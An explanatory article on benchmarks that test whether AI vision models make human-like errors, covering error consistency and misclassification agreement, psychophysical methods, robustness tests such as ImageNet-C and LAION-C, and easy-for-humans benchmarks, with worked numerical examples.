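# Benchmarks for human-like errors and generalisation in AI perception

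## What it means for a machine to fail like a human

Benchmarks for human-like errors test whether an AI system makes the same mistakes as people. Most of them test vision. An ordinary benchmark measures the share of items a system gets right. A test of human-like errors must also record which items the system got wrong, what it answered instead, and how people answered the same items. Psychologists developed much of the method to study human sight and hearing.

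Suppose a person and a program each name the object in the same 160 photographs, and each gets 120 right. Both score 75%, but they may have missed the same 40 photographs or 40 completely different ones. If their errors are unrelated, the program will miss about a quarter of the 40 photographs the person missed, so they will have about 10 misses in common by chance.

| How the misses fall | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
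|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 40 photographs | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| Independently of each other | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| On entirely different photographs | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Researchers call the person and the program *observers*, and call one presentation of one item, with the observer's answer, a *trial*. In the middle row, the two observers are independent, yet they have the same outcome, both right or both wrong, on 100 of 160 trials. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this chance overlap as their baseline. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), here 62.5%. It rises quickly with accuracy. Two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will have the same outcome on about 90% of trials, so raw overlap is weak evidence that two observers tend to fail on the same items.

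Something close to the 75% case has happened in a laboratory. *Humans Beat Deep Networks at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared people with several image-recognition networks on objects seen from odd viewpoints. People did better, but when the experimenters cut the viewing time, human accuracy fell to the networks' level. The error patterns of people and networks still differed.

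### Accuracy, shared errors and shared wrong labels

Three comparisons are often confused under the term "human-level". One is of accuracy alone. *HumanSightBench* (2026) makes this comparison using 2,876 visual items that people find easy. Human checkers confirm that each item is solvable, so a model's failure indicates a gap in capability. The benchmark can't show much about whether a model fails as people do, because people rarely fail on easy items.

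Comparing *which* items two observers get wrong requires items hard enough that both make errors, but not so hard that both are guessing. The usual measure is error consistency (EC), which Geirhos and colleagues calculate by applying Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, to whether each observer got each item right or wrong. An EC of 0 means the observers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

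Two observers can misclassify the same photograph in different ways. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems with almost equal accuracy, where one classifies bears as cats and the other classifies them as books. They also compare the problem to marking a multiple-choice exam. A teacher who knows which questions two students got wrong knows something about their learning. If the students also keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading.

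Their measure, misclassification agreement (MA), uses only the items both observers get wrong and corrects for each observer's tendency to favour certain answers. Two observers who both say "dog" whenever they are unsure will often match without having been misled by the same thing, so MA discounts those matches. Using only joint errors can leave little data. In the 160-photograph example with unrelated misses, MA would rest on ten pairs of answers.

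In real data, people can fail on the same pictures without choosing the same wrong label. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with one another on distorted photographs. Under mild distortion, EC was similarly high for random noise and blur, so with either distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures as one another. But they chose the same wrong label much more often under noise than under blur.

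A different problem arises when an input has no correct answer. Geirhos and colleagues used a program to replace the surface of objects in photographs with the texture of something else, for example giving a cat's outline an elephant's skin. "Cat" and "elephant" are both defensible labels, so an experimenter must declare one of them correct before computing EC on such pictures. An experimenter can also measure whether each observer favours shape or texture, and whether a model shares people's preference for shape. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), networks differ from people in lacking this shape bias and in disagreeing with them about which images are hard.

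Pictures of this kind also show *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs a model learned from. Engineers call the shifted test inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD. The definition fits machines better than people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues point out that people learn from a lifetime of varied experience rather than a finite, controlled training set, so it is unclear which pictures should count as unfamiliar to a person. They therefore measure unfamiliarity by how far human accuracy drops.

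These comparisons give only indirect evidence of how an observer reaches its answers. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list by different procedures but return the same result, so the output doesn't reveal which one was used. If two observers' errors overlap no more than chance predicts, they are probably using different strategies, and this inference is stronger than inferring a shared strategy from shared errors.

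### Psychophysics, molar and molecular

The experiments behind these comparisons come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's reports depend on the physical properties of a stimulus. Gustav Fechner established the field with a book in 1860. Its standard tool today is the *forced choice*, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. A cautious person will say "yes, I saw something" less readily than a bold one with equally good eyesight, and making both of them choose removes most of that difference.

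*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a typical task. On each of 300 trials, 59 participants looked at a central cross with a striped patch on either side and pressed a key to indicate which patch had the higher contrast. The share of trials on which a participant chose the right-hand patch, plotted against the contrast difference, forms an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. When the patches are nearly alike, the choices split evenly, and as the difference grows they converge on one side. A *threshold* is the point on this curve that marks the smallest difference an observer judges correctly at an agreed rate. In two-choice tasks, experimenters often set this rate near 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

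The same procedure works on a program. *PsyPhy* (2016) adapts a matching task in which the observer sees a sample image and picks its match from two alternatives. Altering the images step by step produces a performance curve for the model, which an experimenter can compare with the human curve.

Experimenters also control how long people see each image. Given time, a person will move their eyes, look again and reason about a photograph, while most image classifiers process it in a single pass. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) notes that a display of 100 milliseconds (ms) rules out eye movements. People can still categorise most images correctly after so short a display. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports mean human accuracy of 92.8% on a categorisation task with two seconds of viewing. At 100 ms,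 people kept 92% of that accuracy, or about 85%.

An experimenter can shorten the effective viewing time further by following the picture immediately with a *mask*, a second image that interferes with the processing of the first. In a talk on this method, Thomas Klein reported that people who had only 16.6 ms before the mask could still sort images into eight categories at rates far above chance. In the experiments that supplied the human data for Geirhos and colleagues, people saw each picture for longer, 200 ms, and then chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair.

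Thresholds and percentages are averages, and a model can match them without matching any individual's answers. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) trained a model to compare correlations shown in charts. The model's thresholds fell within or right next to the confidence intervals of human thresholds at all six levels tested, which is good evidence that it performs like the average viewer on this task. However, the simulated participants judged newly generated charts, so the comparison cannot show whether the model and a person would make mistakes on the same charts.

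*Human-Like Attention?* (2026) tested people and chat models that accept images on visual search tasks, in which the observer looks for a target among distractors. Across 18 experimental conditions, the two groups' error rates correlated at 0.82, so what was hard for people was mostly hard for the models. But a breakdown of the same data by target position showed that people did better when the target was near the centre of the screen and worse when it was on the left, while the models' error rates barely changed.

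According to Geirhos and colleagues, David Green argued in 1964, in work on hearing, that psychophysics should aim to predict a person's response to each stimulus, not just their percentage correct, let alone an average over many people. He called the trial-by-trial approach "molecular" and the pooled approach "molar". He also predicted that once models of perception became good enough, accuracy would no longer be useful for choosing between them.

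Hearing researchers continued to use the approach. In *A profile analysis model*, Berg (1992) used it to estimate how much weight a listener gives to each frequency in a complex sound and how much the listener's answers vary.

The variability is large. In a typical two-choice experiment with noisy stimuli near threshold, a person who sees the same trials twice gives the same answer on only about 75% of them, compared with 50% for random guessing. This limits how often any model can match a person's answers. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* gives bounds for the best possible model in a two-choice task. If a person repeats 75% of their own answers, that model would match them on between 75% and about 85% of trials.

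Because people sometimes disagree with one another, a model's imperfect agreement with them may not be a flaw. The sensible reference is the *human ceiling*, the level of agreement between people on the same items. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that none of the image classifiers they tested came close to this ceiling on distorted photographs.

### Perceptual limits

People make few mistakes on clear photographs viewed at leisure, so experimenters restrict what the observer can take in. These *perceptual limits* all have everyday counterparts:

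- Brief exposure: a road sign glimpsed from a fast train.
- Low contrast: a grey car in fog.
- Noise: the grain in a phone picture taken at night.
- Blur: a face across the street, without one's glasses.
- Peripheral viewing: a word at the edge of the page while the eyes rest on the middle.
- Too many objects: keys on a cluttered desk.

Noise, blur and low contrast change the image itself, so an experimenter can give the same degraded picture to a person and a program. The effects of short exposure time and peripheral viewing are harder to match because they depend on how human eyes and brains work, and a standard image classifier has no equivalent of a brief glance or peripheral vision. To impose those limits on a model, the experimenter must build in a substitute, and the result then depends partly on how good the substitute is.

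### The machines under test

The older results mostly concern *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which pass an image through layers of small filters, each applied across the whole image (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023, *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*). Training adjusts the filters, and the first layers come to respond to simple features, such as edges at particular angles, while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns.

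A *vision transformer* (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other, however distant, from the first layer on. Classifiers of both kinds commonly learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and return a probability for each of 1,000 fine-grained categories. To compare such a network with people choosing among 16 broad categories, Geirhos and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities within each broad category, so the value for "dog" is the average across all the dog breeds.

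*CLIP-type models* learn from images paired with text. One network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and training brings the encodings of matching pairs closer together. The model classifies an image by finding the candidate label whose encoding is closest to the image's.

*Multimodal chat models* such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 are language models that accept images and reply in prose. Their answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, so researchers need a separate step to classify the mistakes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compared how people and models describe scenes, used categories such as failing to detect an object, misidentifying it, and reporting one that was not there. Researchers use the term "vision-language model" for both CLIP-type and chat models, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

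### Why anyone wants such a test

Neuroscientists use neural networks as working models of human vision, but a model that matches human accuracy while making different mistakes from people is a doubtful explanation of how people see. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that there is dispute over whether these networks suit that role at all. People who deploy AI systems have a more practical reason to care about human-like errors. Xu, Dickens and colleagues argue that such errors make a model more predictable, because its users have some idea of where it will go wrong.

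Error patterns can also expose *shortcuts*, rules that work on the training images for the wrong reason, such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it. The shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on ordinary photographs, so researchers use unusual ones to tell the two rules apart.

Others doubt that machines need to resemble humans in this way. Celeghin and colleagues observe that, from an engineering standpoint, exceeding human performance is desirable and biological plausibility is not required. Geirhos and colleagues add that a group of models working together gains most when its members' errors are independent. By the same reasoning, it might be better for a machine to make different mistakes from the person checking it.

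## What robustness and perception benchmarks measure, and what they miss

Engineers usually test where an image model will fail with a *robustness benchmark*, which distorts the test photographs and measures how much accuracy the model keeps, rather than by comparing its mistakes with people's. Other researchers collect questions that people find easy and count how many a model gets wrong. Both kinds of test produce a percentage. In 2025 and 2026, the best models beat people on heavily distorted photographs, but the best model failed on nine out of ten visual puzzles in a set that people solve almost every time.

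### Scoring a model on ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was the standard test of this kind for years. It contains ImageNet's validation photographs, distorted by software in 15 ways that cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each distortion has five levels of severity, so there are 75 distorted versions of every photograph. Researchers are meant to use these images only for testing, because the aim is to measure how a model handles distortions it was not trained on.

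Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does, so a raw error rate would mix the weakness of the model with the difficulty of the distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. For each distortion:

Corruption Error = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

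The average over the 15 distortions is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error rate on clean photographs, so it measures only the errors the distortions add.

The two versions can rank networks differently. Suppose a reference network's error rates at the five severities are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and a newer network's are 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85%. The sums are 350 and 280, so the newer network has a Corruption Error of 80%. If the error rates on clean photographs are 40% for the reference network and 20% for the newer one, distortion adds 150 points to the reference network's total (350 − 5 × 40) and 180 to the newer network's (280 − 5 × 20), so the relative figure is 120%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes at every severity, but distortion raises its error rate by more percentage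 points on average.

Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a much more accurate classifier than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become better at recognising objects in general but hardly any better at withstanding distortion, and they called these supposedly superhuman systems "decidedly subhuman". They based the comparison with people on earlier studies and everyday observation, and did not measure human accuracy on ImageNet-C. An mCE measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it doesn't show how the model compares with a person.

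A companion set, ImageNet-P, comes a little closer to studying individual answers. It contains sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from one frame to the next, and the score is how often the model's answer changes too. ResNet-18 gave neighbouring frames different answers 15.6% of the time when they differed only by a small change of scale. This score is a useful measure of instability, but it compares the model's answers only with each other, not with people's.

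### When the distortions became familiar

ImageNet-C scores were easy to interpret when models learned mostly from clean, curated photographs. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred, grainy and badly compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for such models. A high score might mean that a model generalises well, or only that its training data contained the test distortions.

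The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence. Searching for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions in LAION, a large public collection of web images, easily turned up similar pictures. Recent models also scored about the same on a simplified 16-category version of ImageNet-C, with most near the maximum score. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION, while the paper's new test set, LAION-C, was about 70 units away. Difficulty alone is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar, because an image can also be hard when little of the object is left to see. The distance measure is better evidence that the new images are unlike those in LAION.

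LAION-C has six distortions, all deliberately artificial:

- Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the photograph.
- Glitched: parts of the image shift sideways and the colour channels slip out of line.
- Vertical Lines: short coloured strokes replace the image.
- Geometric Shapes: overlapping squares, circles and stars cover the object.
- Stickers: small patches from other photographs land at random on the image.
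- Luminance Checkerboard: the squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker.

Nineteen students each classified 600 of these pictures in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 category icons, with a small bonus for high accuracy. The viewing time was over ten times the 200 ms used in the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues drew on, so the main limit on perception was the distortion rather than the viewing time.

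| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

The best model beat the best person on four distortions, came within a point on Glitched and lost on Mosaic. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. The best person on each distortion was therefore the best of about six people, while the best model was chosen from a far larger group and differed between distortions. It is fairer to compare one model with the average person. The model with the highest overall score, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, was about level with the average person on Mosaic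 and Glitched and well ahead on the other four. Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed every model on distorted images.

Li and colleagues also tested two chat models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. Both did better than the average person, who scored 47.0%, but worse than the best human scores, which averaged 55.2%.

### Questions that people find easy

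*HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the format of Ishihara plates, the colour-blindness tests in which dots of a slightly different colour form a character within a field of dots. Each of its 83,850 generated images conceals two characters. In the easier task, they form a number from 10 to 99. In the harder task, they are any pair drawn from 58 letters and digits, and the answer is case-sensitive. Sixteen volunteers, who each attempted 100 images per task, scored 99.4% on the easier task and 93.3% on the harder one. GPT-4.1, the best of nine chat models, scored 33.6% and 3.0%.

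The same model scored 100% and 80% when the characters appeared in plain white on black, so its main difficulty was with the dots rather than with reading. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 96.5% and 94.5% after training on 2,000 examples, so the dots do carry enough information for a machine. Shrinking the pictures from 900 to 300 pixels across raised GPT-4.1's score on the number task from 34% to 49%, in a sample of 100 images. Grover and colleagues suggest that shrinking blurs the dots together and brings out the larger shape, much as squinting does for a person. They ran these tests in May 2025, and the models have since had several successors, so the scores may not describe current models.

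In July 2026 the gap was still very large on a different kind of task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 17 puzzles that require the observer to look back and forth across an image. For example, the observer counts the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view, or follows a rope through its crossings and lists the labels along the way. A program draws each puzzle, which fixes the correct answer, and an image generator then makes the drawing look more like a photograph.

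The benchmark has 85 items, five for each of 17 puzzles. Three people, working at their own pace, averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, the best of six chat models, solved nine items (10.6%) and none in 11 of the puzzles. Raising its reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6% but multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold. Models that could write and run their own image-processing code did better, scoring up to 50.6%, but took 12 to 15 minutes per item. Five items are too few to rank models on any one puzzle, and three people are a small sample, but neither limitation could explain the gap of 85 percentage points between people and GPT-5.5.

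*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) tests a wider range of abilities. Its 2,876 questions fall into 21 ability groups, including counting, tracing lines, recognising mirror images and reading charts. To be included, a question had to be answered correctly by three adults, working independently, within 60 seconds. They were allowed to zoom in. The team also removed questions that a model could answer without the picture, and then those that models already answered too easily. The benchmark reports no average human score, because questions that any of the three adults got wrong were excluded.

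GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. Three open-source models scored between 24.0% and 42.2%. Counting was the hardest ability, with no model above 27.5%. The scoring is lenient, since a question counts as solved if any one of three attempts is right. However, the way questions were selected may have lowered some models' scores. The team used models to remove easy questions but does not name them, and any tested model used in this screening would have lost questions it could answer. Another language model graded the answers, and the team reports no manual check of its grading.

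Differences in how researchers chose the test items explain much of the conflict between *HumanSightBench* and LAION-C. For *HumanSightBench*, they chose questions that people can answer and kept those that models often get wrong, so the 65.6% figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra makes mistakes in everyday use. LAION-C tends to favour models because its distortions remove much of what people rely on. The same model can therefore beat people on LAION-C and trail far behind them on *HumanSightBench*.

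### Sorting errors by kind

In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) both counted and sorted models' mistakes. Nine models, released between 2017 and 2025, described 200 images, using one sentence per image. Half of the images came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and half were film frames showing complicated social behaviour, such as a boy who laughs and yelps while a nurse vaccinates him. Twenty people described each image, another 50 voted for the best description, and the winner became the reference. The researchers scored every other description, human or machine, by its similarity in meaning to the reference, calculated from a language model's numerical encodings of the two sentences.

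On the film frames, the four older captioning programs scored below even the human descriptions with the fewest votes, while the five chat models scored close to the human descriptions with the most votes. The film frames might have been in the chat models' training data, so Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the test with 100 images that had never been online and got similar results.

Besides missed, misidentified and invented objects, they looked for important objects that a model recognised but left out of its description. A fifth kind of error, which they call spatial dependence, concerns which parts of the image a description relies on. They covered about a third of the image at a time with a black mask and measured how much worse each description got. They recorded an error if the regions that mattered for the model differed from those that mattered for people by clearly more than people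 differ from one another.

By 2025, chat models still made spatial dependence errors on these images but almost none of the other four kinds. Spatial dependence errors also harmed the descriptions least. Similarity to the reference averaged 0.71 for descriptions with no errors, 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error, and 0.38 for those that mentioned an invented object. A chat model can therefore describe an image fairly well while relying on a different part of it than people do.

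The trend over the decade is probably real, but two features of the method make it less certain. For the older programs, the researchers identified errors from the output of a built-in object detector. For chat models, whose inner workings are not public, they asked follow-up questions such as what a person near the wall was holding. This change of procedure could explain part of the decline. Each judgement of spatial dependence also rests on a correlation across only three mask positions. Because the study uses a human description as the reference, it shows how models differ from people, but not whether people who describe a scene badly make the same errors as a model that does.

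### What the percentages leave out

GPT-4o averaged 54.1% on LAION-C, close to the 55.2% for the best human scores, but these averages combine very different results. GPT-4o was 17 points ahead on Luminance Checkerboard and 15 points behind on Mosaic. On Stickers the scores were nearly equal, at 36.5% and 35.7%, but GPT-4o and the people may have recognised different pictures. Models with similar scores can also solve different items. On ActiveVision, the six models all scored between 2% and 11%, but there was no item that all six solved.

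Li and colleagues calculated error consistency as well as accuracy, and it reached only about 0.4 between models and people. But only one participant saw each picture, so their data can't show how often two people would have failed on the same picture. Without that figure, it is hard to know how far 0.4 falls short of the agreement between people.

Scoring answers as right or wrong also discards the wrong answers themselves. In one *HumanSightBench* question, a jagged speech bubble contains the made-up word "cirto". Four models, with three attempts each, all answered "Grito", which is Spanish for "shout". In another, where stripes conceal a panda, the same models variously answered cat, tiger and fox. All four models score zero on both questions, but the unanimous "Grito" suggests that they replaced the printed word with one they expected, while the mix of animals suggests that they picked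 up local details and missed the overall shape. A hurried reader might well read "Grito" too, but the benchmark can't test this because its questions are ones that people find easy.

In the dot-pattern test, people's few mistakes on letters were mostly confusions such as "s" for "S" or "c" for "C". Models sometimes produced whole phrases, such as "MUST SEE", or labelled the picture an Ishihara test and gave no answer. The scoring program of Grover and colleagues keeps the first two letters or digits of a reply and marks them right or wrong, so a capitalisation error and an invented phrase are both simply marked wrong.

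A low score can even come from a bias in how a model answers. Two ActiveVision puzzles ask which parts of a pair of panels differ. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and never reported a false one, the same result as always answering "none". With reasoning turned off, it missed 73% of the differences and falsely reported differences in 21% of the identical parts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to a response bias towards "same". Accuracy alone would not have revealed this bias, which psychophysicists try to avoid by using forced-choice tasks.

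The same severity level means different things for different distortions. In LAION-C, level 3 is 400 patches for Stickers, 600 figures for Geometric Shapes and a range of brightness changes for Luminance Checkerboard. At level 3, one large vision transformer was right on 95.1% of pictures with Luminance Checkerboard and 35.8% with Mosaic. An average over distortions therefore depends on where the designers set the levels. ImageNet-C adjusts for difficulty by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's, but the distortions that are hard for AlexNet may not be the ones that are hard for people.

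Matching the distortions physically doesn't solve this either. Geometric Shapes and Stickers cover similar shares of the object at each level, from a little over 60% at the lowest to a little over 90% at the highest. Average human accuracy was also similar, at 34.3% and 29.1%, but the best model's accuracy differed by nearly 28 points between the two. Xu, Dickens and colleagues avoid the problem by defining severity as the drop in human accuracy.

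Some distorted pictures may be unrecognisable to people. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities in ImageNet-C as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", but did not test which objects people could still recognise. Li and colleagues deliberately set their highest levels so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. At the highest level of Stickers, patches cover about 92% of the object on average, and even a model trained on the distortion got only about 14% of the pictures right, compared with about 6% for guessing. Failing on a picture that people can't recognise lowers a model's average as much as failing on one that any person could name, though only the second failure shows that the model misses something people see.

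Scores above the human level are hard to interpret. On Stickers, the best model beat the best person by almost 18 points, but Li and colleagues suspect that some of this lead comes from the background that still shows between the patches. A model might answer "boat" because of a strip of water, for example, when the boat itself is hidden. They conclude that on tests like theirs, further gains in accuracy now make a model less like a person. The error consistency figures support this, since they fall in the same range as those of much older and less accurate models. Higher accuracy might bring a model's errors closer to people's up to the human level, but a model that scores above that level must be succeeding on pictures where people fail.

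### Accuracy as an engineering target

Many engineers would accept all of this and keep measuring accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C partly to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. If a car's camera can detect a pedestrian in fog too thick for the driver to see through, it would be a mistake to make the camera fail as the driver does. Li and colleagues have doubts about how human-like the models are, but they call their main result "reassuring" because the models handled distortions they had probably never been trained on.

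Accuracy is a sound measure as long as the test resembles the conditions in which the model will be used. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over distortions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Their score, however, weights all 15 distortions equally, so blur from frosted glass counts as much as a change in daylight. The distortions in LAION-C are meant never to occur naturally and stand in for unforeseen conditions. Whether success on them carries over to other unforeseen conditions depends on how the model achieved it.

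If a model identified the sticker-covered objects from their backgrounds, it should do well when objects appear in their usual surroundings and badly when a boat stands in a car park. Another model could get the same score by using the visible fragments of the object, and it would not have this weakness. An engineer choosing between them needs to know which pictures each model got wrong and what it answered instead, even if neither model has to resemble a person.

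## How agreement in errors is measured, and how uncertain the figures are

Error consistency (EC) is simple to calculate, but the score still depends on how accurate the two observers are, and with a few hundred pictures it can easily be off by 0.1. A 2025 re-analysis of widely used data confirmed that people agree with one another more than any of 52 models agrees with people, but it could not separate any of those models from its neighbours in the ranking.

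### Error consistency, worked through

Suppose Anna, Ben and a model each name the objects in the same 1,000 distorted pictures. Anna and Ben each get 750 right, and the model gets 900 right. Anna and Ben are both right or both wrong on 776 pictures, and the number is the same for Anna and the model.

| | Anna and Ben | Anna and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 638 | 713 |
| Both wrong | 138 | 63 |
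| Only Anna right | 112 | 37 |
| Only the other right | 112 | 187 |
| Same outcome | 776 | 776 |
| Same outcome expected by chance | 625 | 700 |
| Error consistency | 0.40 | 0.25 |

By chance alone, Anna and Ben would have the same outcome on 62.5% of the pictures, as in the earlier example with 160 photographs. For Anna and the model, the figure is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70%. EC is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess there could be:

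κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For Anna and Ben this is (0.776 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375 = 0.40. For Anna and the model it is (0.776 − 0.700) ÷ 0.300 = 0.25. Both pairs have the same raw overlap, but Anna and the model would have overlapped more by chance because the model is so often right.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) rewrites the EC formula so that its numerator is twice the covariance between the model's outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the share of people who get each picture right. A positive EC therefore means that the model tends to succeed on the pictures people find easy and fail on the ones they find hard.

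Differences in difficulty between pictures can therefore raise EC. Suppose half of the pictures show light fog, where Anna and Ben are each right 95% of the time, and half show heavy fog, where they are each right 55% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated within each half. Over the whole set, each is right 75% of the time and their EC is 0.21, because both do worse in heavy fog. Calculating EC separately for each strength of distortion and then averaging removes the agreement caused by differences in strength. Some agreement caused by difficulty remains, because some pictures show less of the object than others at the same strength.

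### Unequal accuracy limits the score

Anna and the model can't reach an EC of 1. The model got 150 more pictures right than Anna did, so only the model was right on at least 150 pictures. Their overlap therefore can't exceed 85%, and their EC can't exceed (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30 = 0.50. Geirhos and colleagues give the general rule that the highest possible overlap is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. For a person who is right 75% of the time, the limits are as follows.

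| Model's accuracy | Overlap expected by chance | Highest possible overlap | Highest possible EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 55% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 70% | 85% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 80% | 0.27 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 76% | 0.06 |

A model that is always right has an EC of exactly 0 with any person who makes mistakes. Its overlap with Anna, for example, equals Anna's accuracy, which is also the overlap expected by chance. If both observers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero, so EC is undefined. Accuracy also limits how low EC can go. Two observers with 75% accuracy must both be right on at least half of the pictures, so their EC can't fall below −0.33. Only two observers with 50% accuracy can reach −1.

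In their supplement, Geirhos and colleagues write that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". This dependence affects one of their own results. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average EC was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. With shape as the right answer, people averaged 77.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 got 18%. At those accuracies, the highest EC the network could have had is about 0.12, so part of the gap between 0.068 and 0.331 is due to the network's low accuracy.

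The limit now matters at high accuracy, because the best models beat people on many distorted pictures. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* points out that a model's EC with people must approach 0 as its accuracy on such pictures nears 100%. A drop in EC from one generation of models to the next could therefore come from higher accuracy alone.

### How far people agree with one another

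An EC of 0.25 has to be judged against the human ceiling, the EC between people, which varies a great deal from pair to pair. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports an average EC of 0.489 across the 45 pairs formed by ten people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. An experiment with only two or three people could easily produce a human ceiling far from that average.

The same paper checks whether the usual comparison favours models. Researchers usually score a model against each person separately and average the results, and matching a whole group on average might be easier than matching one erratic individual. The paper therefore scores each person against the other nine in the same way. The average was 0.487, almost the same as before, so the comparison seems fair, at least for this group.

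A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, so the average agreement between people is not a true upper limit. For example, a model could be right wherever Anna and Ben are both right, wrong wherever both are wrong, and match each of them on half of the 224 pictures where only one of them is right. It would then match each person on 888 pictures and have an EC of 0.70 with each, although Anna and Ben's EC with each other is only 0.40. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* describes a method for finding the best possible set of answers and its EC, which gives a proper maximum.

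A model that scores above the human average may have captured what people have in common without their individual lapses. That would be a good result, but it wouldn't make the model more human than people are. Some people are also more typical than others, and the most typical person in the group of ten scored 0.616 against the rest.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

EC depends only on whether answers are right or wrong. Suppose Anna and another model each get 750 of 1,000 pictures right, choosing from the labels bear, cat, dog and book. They are both wrong on 200 pictures, all of which show bears, and each is wrong alone on 50 more. They have the same outcome on 90% of the pictures, so their EC is 0.73, which is very high. Their answers to the 200 bear pictures were:

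| | Model: cat | Model: dog | Model: book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: cat | 36 | 22 | 22 | 80 |
| Anna: dog | 22 | 20 | 18 | 60 |
| Anna: book | 22 | 18 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

Anna and the model chose the same wrong label on 36 + 20 + 20 = 76 pictures, or 38%. Each answered "cat" 40% of the time, "dog" 30% and "book" 30%, so chance alone would produce matches on 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 34%. Misclassification agreement (MA) applies Cohen's kappa to this table, which gives (0.38 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.06. Anna and the model tend to get the same pictures wrong, but the model's wrong label for a bear barely helps predict Anna's.

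Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in real data when they calculated EC and MA for every pair of observers, human or model, on 14 sets of distorted pictures. Pairs with high EC and low MA came mostly from heavily distorted sets, where both observers did badly, while those with low EC and fairly high MA came mostly from easy sets, where there were few errors to compare.

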